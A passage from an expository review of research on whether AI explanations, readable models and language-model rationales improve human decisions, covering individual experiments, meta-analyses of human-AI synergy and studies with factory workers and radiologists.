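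The last two apartments were used to test whether people would notice a mistake. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions were much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. For the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups departed from the prediction by similar amounts, and people without a model gave better estimates than people with one.

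In terms of DARPA's chain, the readable model improved people's mental models but not their performance. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same main results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the model:

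```
weight of advice  =  |final estimate − first estimate|
                     ---------------------------------
                     |model's prediction − first estimate|
```

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ clearly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected the two bad predictions about as well as everyone else.

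Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the harm in the first two experiments came partly from information overload, with the weights drawing attention away from the apartment. They also thought people who had just guessed the model's high figure might have stuck close to it. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they dropped the guessing step and showed some participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less than those who saw a black box. There was no clear difference between the two groups when the message was shown.

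The harm returned without any guessing, so guessing can't be the whole cause. The effect of the message is consistent with overload. A hospital could use a similar warning when a patient is unlike most of those in the data. But the evidence on mistakes comes from only a few unusual apartments and one type of model, so the size of the effect might be quite different elsewhere.

### Rules and highlights for black boxes

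*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations called anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions that fixes a black box's prediction for a particular case, whatever the values of the other features. It looks like one line of a rule list, but it comes from a separate method and describes one prediction rather than the whole model.

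The researchers recruited 300 people. Half predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend, a task on which the AI was right about 69% of the time. The other half used census data to predict who had a high income, a task on which the AI was right about 84% of the time. In each half, 50 people worked without the AI, 50 saw its prediction, and 50 saw its prediction with an anchor. Each person judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

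On the census data, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but they did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. On the COMPAS data, there were no significant differences among the three groups. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the AI-only group, they could have wrongly concluded from the census results that explanations improve decisions.

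People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the anchors didn't measurably improve that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI were more accurate than the predictions they received, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. The anchors also didn't meaningfully slow people's decisions, perhaps because the rules were very quick to read or because people paid them little attention.

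Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance of producing human-AI synergy by using AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two of them, people decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and those who did well earned a bonus they couldn't get by copying the AI.

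One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. On all three tasks, people with AI did better than people or AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit.

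On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the averages hide these opposite effects. On the book reviews, people with explanations did about five percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to see, so people learned to be wary of it.

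The quality of the explanations does not seem to have been the main problem. When one of the researchers chose convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, people rated this help more highly, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers also showed the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy still didn't rise, perhaps because someone who suspects that a recommendation is wrong may not know the right answer.

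A benefit from explanations was harder to show in these experiments than in most, because people in the comparison group could see the AI's confidence. Explanations might have shown a larger benefit if those people had seen only the AI's recommendation.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a chart of feature weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people decide. They had GPT-4o predict whether people in census data had a high income and whether students would pass a course. Its predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the instructions. GPT-4o also wrote three explanations for each prediction, one neutral, one mildly persuasive and one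 extremely persuasive.

The 320 participants each judged 20 cases, either with the prediction alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only predictions, but the increase was not significant for either persuasive version. The extremely persuasive text may have been too forceful to be convincing.

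If the AI is usually right, people who follow it more should make more correct decisions. That didn't happen, and an exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests why. With predictions alone, people were noticeably more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed the AI more often, but much of the increase was in following wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further testing.

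Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the prediction from the explanation by showing them to the same people one after the other. Their 27 participants each solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel that completed a pattern in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

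| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve. This is worrying for doctors and judges, who may check less carefully for errors when they feel sure. The order of the stages may have hidden some benefit of the explanation, though, because people saw it after they had already settled on an answer.

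Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 100 people, in five groups of 20, saw everything at once. Each person solved ten harder puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. People without AI got 25% right, and the four groups with AI got between 54% and 61%. Those four groups saw the AI's answer alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option, and their scores did not differ significantly from one another.

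### A task on which explanations helped

The same researchers got a very different result with LSAT questions. They gave 80 people ten questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and again chose the questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. In the table, "wrong advice corrected" means that the person rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Correct answers |
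|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted far more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so they weren't just deferring to it more. They also did better than the AI alone, which no other group managed. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but Cohen and colleagues found that the difference between this group and each of the others was too large to be due to chance.

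The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study. They were at most two sentences long, and for wrong answers the researchers had deliberately written plausible arguments in the same style. A language model's defence of a wrong answer may contain more visible gaps, which would help a careful reader find the error, but the experiment didn't test this. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

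Other experiments have also found gains, including ones with photos of meals and fake hotel reviews. Alufaisan and colleagues suspect that explanations help only when people find the task intuitive. Most people can compare a list of ingredients with a photo of a meal, but few have a sense of how age and occupation combine to predict income. This fits the results fairly well, though it doesn't explain why highlights failed to help with beer reviews, which is also an intuitive task. Marusich and colleagues also cite Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), who found that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival.

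### People who skip the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations but found that many people barely looked at them, so the explanations had little chance to help.

Participants saw records of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted which ones would drop out. They made an initial prediction, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final one. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which features had influenced it, shown through highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covers 283 people.

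To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

The hidden instruction exaggerates the problem because it was in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues later judged that they had hidden it too well. People also took care with the task itself, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. They spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which suggests they read selectively. Selective reading saves time, but it means an explanation won't expose an error the person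 and the AI share.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text and bar-chart explanations made switching more likely, but they don't seem to have made people much better at telling when the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those shown text explanations switched in 77% of cases where the AI was right and 73% where it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers didn't test these differences between subgroups statistically, so the figures are only a hint that novices are easier to persuade.

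### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may over-rely on AI because they treat any explanation, whatever it contains, as evidence that the system is competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), investigated this with 200 people who judged whether 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Everyone made a first judgement, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw feature attributions from SHAP. The researchers altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time.

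People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. People who rated it as more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up correct judgements for wrong advice. But when the researchers held these attitudes constant, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to be misled. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people examine the advice but also gives them reasons not to.

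The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they didn't assign trust or feelings of responsibility. People who were inclined to follow the AI for other reasons may have later described it as transparent and competent. The direct effect of the explanations was also small. The correlation between seeing explanations and being misled was about 0.1, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment shows that trust and wrong acceptance were correlated, but not that explanations caused much of either.

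### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than a flaw in human thinking. A person can follow the AI with no effort, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits.

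For example, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a correct answer earns 10 cents, and checking always reveals the right answer. Following the AI earns 8 cents on average, and checking earns 10. Anyone who would rather give up 2 cents than spend half a minute checking will follow the AI, including when it is wrong. If a correct answer earned a dollar, checking would earn 20 cents more on average, and more people would do it.

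On this view, explanations have often failed because they didn't make checking easier. If a question is about a passage of text, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in earlier research. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations. The benefit was greater when the explanations took less effort to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes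 were harder.

These results are good evidence that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it, and they make it unlikely that explanations always increase overreliance. They also suggest that some online experiments exaggerate the problem, since a doctor has much more at stake than someone earning a few cents per answer. But doctors are short of time, which makes checking harder for them. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall.

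### Whether the answer can be verified

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes to make sense of the conflicting results with the theory that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. It is not enough for an explanation to be interpretable or to lay out the AI's reasoning. Most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation, so the theory predicts that explanations will usually disappoint.

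Many of the results fit the theory. An anchor shows which facts led to the prediction that a defendant would reoffend, but not whether he will. On an LSAT question, by contrast, a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. The visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the theory, because a correct answer can also be verified in principle. Perhaps checking a written description against a grid of shapes is as much work as solving the puzzle.

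Verification is probably not the only way explanations help. Even random highlighting helped people spot fake hotel reviews, although they couldn't use it to verify anything.

The theory implies that a readable model may do little to help a doctor check a stroke prediction, although it makes the calculation much easier to check. She can verify that the rule list gives the 60-year-old man a risk of 4.6% and that his record is correct. But she can't verify at the time of the decision that his risk really is 4.6%, and even waiting a year would tell her only whether he had a stroke.

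When the evidence for an answer exists, designers can show it to people. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. For each of eight claims, they could open the two documents the AI had used, and then had to choose between using its verdict and doing more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, while the rest saw only how certain it was.

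People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. But they used the documents less often when they had an explanation, mostly returning to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. A fluent explanation can therefore replace the evidence it is supposed to summarise, especially for people who trust the AI more, who most need to check that evidence.

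Putting the documents on the same screen probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a language model in which people clicked on linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations voluntarily, a designer can try to make them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to do this, such as making people wait before they see the explanation or asking for their own decision before showing them the AI's. They called these methods cognitive forcing functions. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less.

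Vasconcelos and colleagues add that, in the same work, forcing people to think also made them accept less of the AI's correct advice, which reduced the benefit. They also note that people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. As with the photos of meals, preferences were a poor guide to the best design. But a hospital that chose the most effective design might find that doctors avoid it.

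The third house-price experiment also somewhat supports deciding first, because people who had written down their own estimates first were not misled by seeing the model's weights. But a first decision can make people reluctant to change their minds, which helps if they were right and hurts if they were wrong. In the visual puzzles, each additional point of initial confidence on the five-point scale lowered the odds that people would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. In the study of university students, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch.

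Another option is to ask for human judgement only when the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to the visual puzzles to calculate what would have happened if the AI's answer had been accepted whenever its most likely option was clearly ahead of the next, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. This would have given 69.5% correct answers, compared with 60.5% when the same people made every decision. Because the calculation was made afterwards, the approach needs testing on new people. It would also remove the person from the clear-cut cases, which the law may not allow for decisions about credit or medical care.

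### The missing test of rule lists

None of these experiments gave people a Bayesian rule list and measured their final decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that other models, including rule lists, might produce different results from theirs. A rule list might overwhelm people less than a set of weights, because it requires no arithmetic and software can highlight the one line that applies. The anchors that Alufaisan and colleagues tested were equally brief but, unlike a rule list, didn't show people the rest of the model.

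A good experiment would have to include cases where the list omits something important, as the stroke list omits heart failure. A doctor who sees the whole list can notice the omission, which she couldn't do from the percentage alone, but she may not then adjust the percentage sensibly. In the last house-price experiment, people who could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and nothing for bedrooms corrected its mistakes less than people who couldn't see the weights.

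## Pooled analyses of the experiments

The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help, and any single result could be due to chance or to something unusual about the task. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies across experiments.

To combine different tasks, researchers need a common scale. The usual one is Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread:

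```
g  =  (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2)
      ----------------------------------------------------- × correction
                       standard deviation
```

The correction factor is slightly below 1 and matters only for small groups. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) used the census experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which people averaged 73% with anchors and 70% with predictions alone. The standard deviation was about 10.6 percentage points, so g is 3 ÷ 10.6, or 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

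The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which mostly come from larger experiments. They usually assume that the true effect varies between experiments, so the pooled figure is the middle of a range of effects, and a particular hospital could see a much larger effect or none.

The pooled analyses compare people who receive AI support with explanations to people who receive no help and, separately, to people who receive AI support without explanations. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

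### How much explanations add

Schemmer and colleagues made the first attempt to pool such experiments, but found only nine usable articles. Haag pooled 14 articles in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024) and expanded the analysis to 27 in 2026. The 2026 version includes 4,589 participants in the comparison with no help and 7,706 in the comparison with AI-only support.

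All three analyses cover only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is fake, and only experiments in which different people saw different versions. The 2026 analysis also leaves out experiments in which people had to predict the model's output, since that is a test of simulatability and not of decisions. These are the pooled effects, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Analysis | Articles | Explained AI against no help | Explained AI against AI-only support |
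|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

People given AI predictions with explanations did much better than people with no help, but the explanations added very little to the predictions alone. The estimate of what explanations add has hardly changed since 2022, but it became statistically significant as more data narrowed the confidence interval until it just excluded zero.

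If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in every 110. That improvement might matter to a bank that makes a million lending decisions a year, but a doctor would not notice it.

Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 gives only a rough estimate, 0.43, of the prediction's contribution, because the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

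The small gain doesn't depend on any one study. When Haag left out each study in turn, the estimate stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. The share of variation between results that chance doesn't explain fell from about half to 15% when Haag removed the five most unusual results. Removing extreme results makes the rest look more alike, but such a large drop suggests that a few experiments account for most of the disagreement.

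The analyses also use different definitions of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted the AI's confidence level as an explanation, and experiments on confidence levels made up about a fifth of the weight in their comparison with AI-only support. Haag treated a prediction with a confidence level as AI-only support. The similar results are reassuring, but the analyses don't measure exactly the same thing.

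### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study with a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Seventeen studies had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were that researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups, or that they excluded people after assigning them.

Excluding participants can create a difference between groups where there was none. For example, researchers might drop everyone who answers too quickly. If explanations take time to read, fewer careless people in the group that sees them will answer quickly enough to be dropped, so the two groups will no longer be comparable. This would make the explanations look worse than they are, but other exclusions could make them look better.

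The average gain over AI-only support was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias (−0.04 to 0.14), 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk (0.11 to 0.45). Without the four high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) included zero, so the evidence that explanations help on average depends partly on those studies.

This doesn't prove that poor methods caused the larger gains, since those four studies may also have used tasks on which explanations help more. The steady rise across the three groups is also missing from Haag's 2024 analysis, where the middle group's average effect of −0.02 was lower than the low-risk group's 0.07. The high-risk studies had the largest gains in both versions, though.

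### The type of explanation

Haag's 2026 analysis also compared the three common types of explanation. The gain over AI-only support was 0.11 for feature attributions (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the gain for feature attributions is significantly different from zero, but the three gains don't differ significantly from one another.

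This result is therefore not a good reason to choose feature attributions. In the 2024 analysis, they had the smallest average gain of the three types, 0.06, compared with 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.18 for examples. The intervals for counterfactuals and examples are also wide enough to include effects that would matter in practice, so the analysis doesn't show that all types work equally well.

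Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. A counterfactual might help a loan officer advise an applicant on what to change, but distract her when she only has to approve or refuse the loan. This is a plausible reason for the mixed results, but the meta-analysis didn't measure fit, so it couldn't test the idea.

### When the AI would do better alone

Neither of these comparisons shows whether the person improves on the AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for human-AI synergy using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

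People with AI performed better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). But they performed worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In this second comparison, the effect size for decisions, as opposed to tasks such as writing, was −0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks:

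| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. The supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* shows that the AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons. If the split had been even, the overall average would have been close to zero, going by a simple average of −0.54 and 0.46.

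Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort on both and more on dividing the work between people and AI. Haag's analysis gives stronger evidence on explanations because it compared groups within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these may have differed in many other ways.

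Even without synergy, a hospital may have reason to keep the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth keeping to catch rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls. Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant figure is the gain over people alone. That gain may be exaggerated, because the researchers found signs that journals were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people.

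### Experiments in which people could learn

The main challenge to these results is that most participants never found out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reports that only ten of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, meaning that they told people the correct answer. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice beforehand.

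Without feedback, a loan officer can't discover that the AI is often wrong about applicants with one missed payment. With it, she might learn to be suspicious whenever she sees that explanation. Berger and colleagues therefore expected explanations to be more useful when people also had feedback. Their estimates of synergy, with 95% credible intervals, were:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
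|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |

When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. That estimate rests on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

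None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have found more synergy for other reasons. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to their analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. One of those features was whether people or the AI did better alone, but not how much better.

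That gap could matter a good deal, because the positive estimate for studies with both explanations and feedback includes two studies in which explanations added no measurable benefit to AI-only support. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as people, and participants achieved synergy even without explanations. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, anchors made no significant difference. Feedback may still help people use explanations, but a high synergy score in such a study isn't evidence that it does.

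The published version, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), has the same estimates but a more cautious title. The paper states that the results are correlational and that researchers need to vary feedback directly.

Berger and colleagues also argue that their results may understate what people can learn, because most of the studies report only average performance across all cases. Suppose a group gets 70% right in the first half of an experiment and 84% in the second, while the AI gets 80% throughout. The group's average is 77%, which counts as a failure to achieve synergy even though the group was outperforming the AI by the end. In three studies with detailed enough data, the researchers found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn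 from.

Feedback like this is rare in practice, though nearly all the experiments that gave it did so after every case. A doctor who prescribes an anticoagulant may wait years to learn whether the patient has a stroke, and if the patient doesn't, the doctor can't tell whether the drug prevented one. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A hospital could let doctors practise on old records with known outcomes, but someone would have to test whether what they learned carried over to new patients.

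### Experiments without enough information

Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic objection from Hullman, Kale and Hartline's *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025). Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments don't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the best response, so it is unfair to conclude that participants used the AI's advice irrationally.

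For example, suppose an experiment asks people whether a defendant will reoffend, but doesn't say how often such defendants reoffend or how often the AI is right. Someone who overrides the AI may lower her score without making a mistake in reasoning, because she had no way of knowing that the AI was more reliable than she was. Guo and colleagues propose a benchmark based on an ideal decision-maker, which requires researchers to state this kind of information.

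The pooled scores still describe how well the participants did, but the objection makes it harder to say why they did badly or whether professionals would do the same. A loan officer who knows her bank's default rate and the model's track record has information that many participants lacked. It is also unclear how the objection affects the comparison with AI-only support, because both groups usually lacked the same information. An explanation might have helped more if people had known how to use it, or less if they had already known when to trust the AI.

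### What the averages hide

Explanations could help considerably in some places and do harm in others even if their average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where they would expect the true effect in a new study to lie. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74 for AI support with explanations compared with AI support without them. A bank that adds explanations could see anything from a medium-sized negative effect to a nearly large positive one. The interval is wide partly because they had only 11 comparisons.

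The effect also differed by type of data. Compared with no help, explained AI improved performance by 0.72 on text but only 0.01 on tables, the kind of data that rule lists use. But seven of the eight comparisons on tables were about predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and six of those came from one article. The small effect on tables may be due more to the difficulty of predicting people's behaviour than to the type of data. The eighth comparison, on census incomes, had an effect of 0.78.

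Hedges' g can also be larger where accuracy improved less. In the same analysis, help from AI with explanations raised accuracy on book reviews from 87.5% to 92%, an effect of 0.87. On the census data it raised accuracy from 64% to 73%, twice as many percentage points, but the effect was 0.78 because individual scores varied more. A hospital deciding whether to pay for such help therefore needs to see the original percentages.

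Haag describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. Explanations generally improved their predictions but also made their decisions reflect the model's biases more closely.

The meta-analyses also share some of their data. The experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues appear in the analyses by Schemmer, Haag and Vaccaro, so agreement among these analyses is weaker confirmation than it would be if each had used new data.

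### Few readable models in the pool

Most of the studies in Haag's analysis used post-hoc explanations, so Haag couldn't compare them with interpretable models. Going by Haag's descriptions, none of the 27 articles tested a rule list. The closest tested anchors or similar rules, but Haag grouped these with counterfactuals, so there is no separate estimate of their effect.

A few of the experiments used simple models. Those by Lai and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, for example, used linear models and highlighted the words or features that counted most. But both compared people who had explained AI only with people who had no help, so they provide no evidence on what the explanations added to the predictions. The pool excludes the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which tested a readable model against a black box, because Haag included only classification tasks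 and participants in those experiments estimated a price.

The gain of 0.09 is therefore mostly an estimate of the effect of adding an explanation to a model people already use. Replacing a black box with a rule list would change the predictions as well as what people can see, so the effect on decisions could be quite different.

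## Professionals and deployed systems

A radiologist can compare a highlighted patch on an X-ray with thousands of others she has seen. Most people in the experiments on explanations had no such experience with their task and little to lose from a mistake. Explanations might therefore help professionals more than online volunteers, but they might also help less, because an expert may already have noticed what the explanation points to.

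### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested the same kind of explanation on two professions. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photos of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and all workers had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Workers randomly assigned to one group also saw a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

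In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw an AI's score, and about half also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score.

Because most of the images were normal, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of abnormal images people caught and the share of normal images they passed. Someone who passed every image would score 50%.

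| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

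The factory workers came close to appropriate reliance. With heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and nearly three-quarters of them did better than the AI alone. They worked just as fast, at about five seconds per board.

With heatmaps, the radiologists also followed more correct predictions, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. They found no more lesions than they did without heatmaps. Their balanced accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms. Going by the figures in the table, the share of healthy X-rays they correctly identified as healthy rose from about 68% to 77%. That spares some patients an unnecessary scan, but the overall pattern looks more like the greater deference to AI in many online experiments than like better detection of the AI's mistakes.

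The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five images in each experiment, so the results on wrong predictions are less certain than the rest. Defects and lesions were also more common in the experiments than in these professionals' normal work.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a factory worker can check what the heatmap shows. She compares the marked spot with the picture of the faultless board and sees whether a component is missing. A faint shadow on an X-ray may still be ambiguous after the heatmap marks it. This fits Fok's theory that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

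Expertise seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with Mechanical Turk workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

### When the advice is always right

Doctors who are not radiologists often have to read X-rays at night or in rural hospitals. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine with 106 radiologists. Each participant reviewed eight patients and received a short history, a chest X-ray and a suggested diagnosis for each one. For half the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area on which the diagnosis was based. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced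 radiologist.

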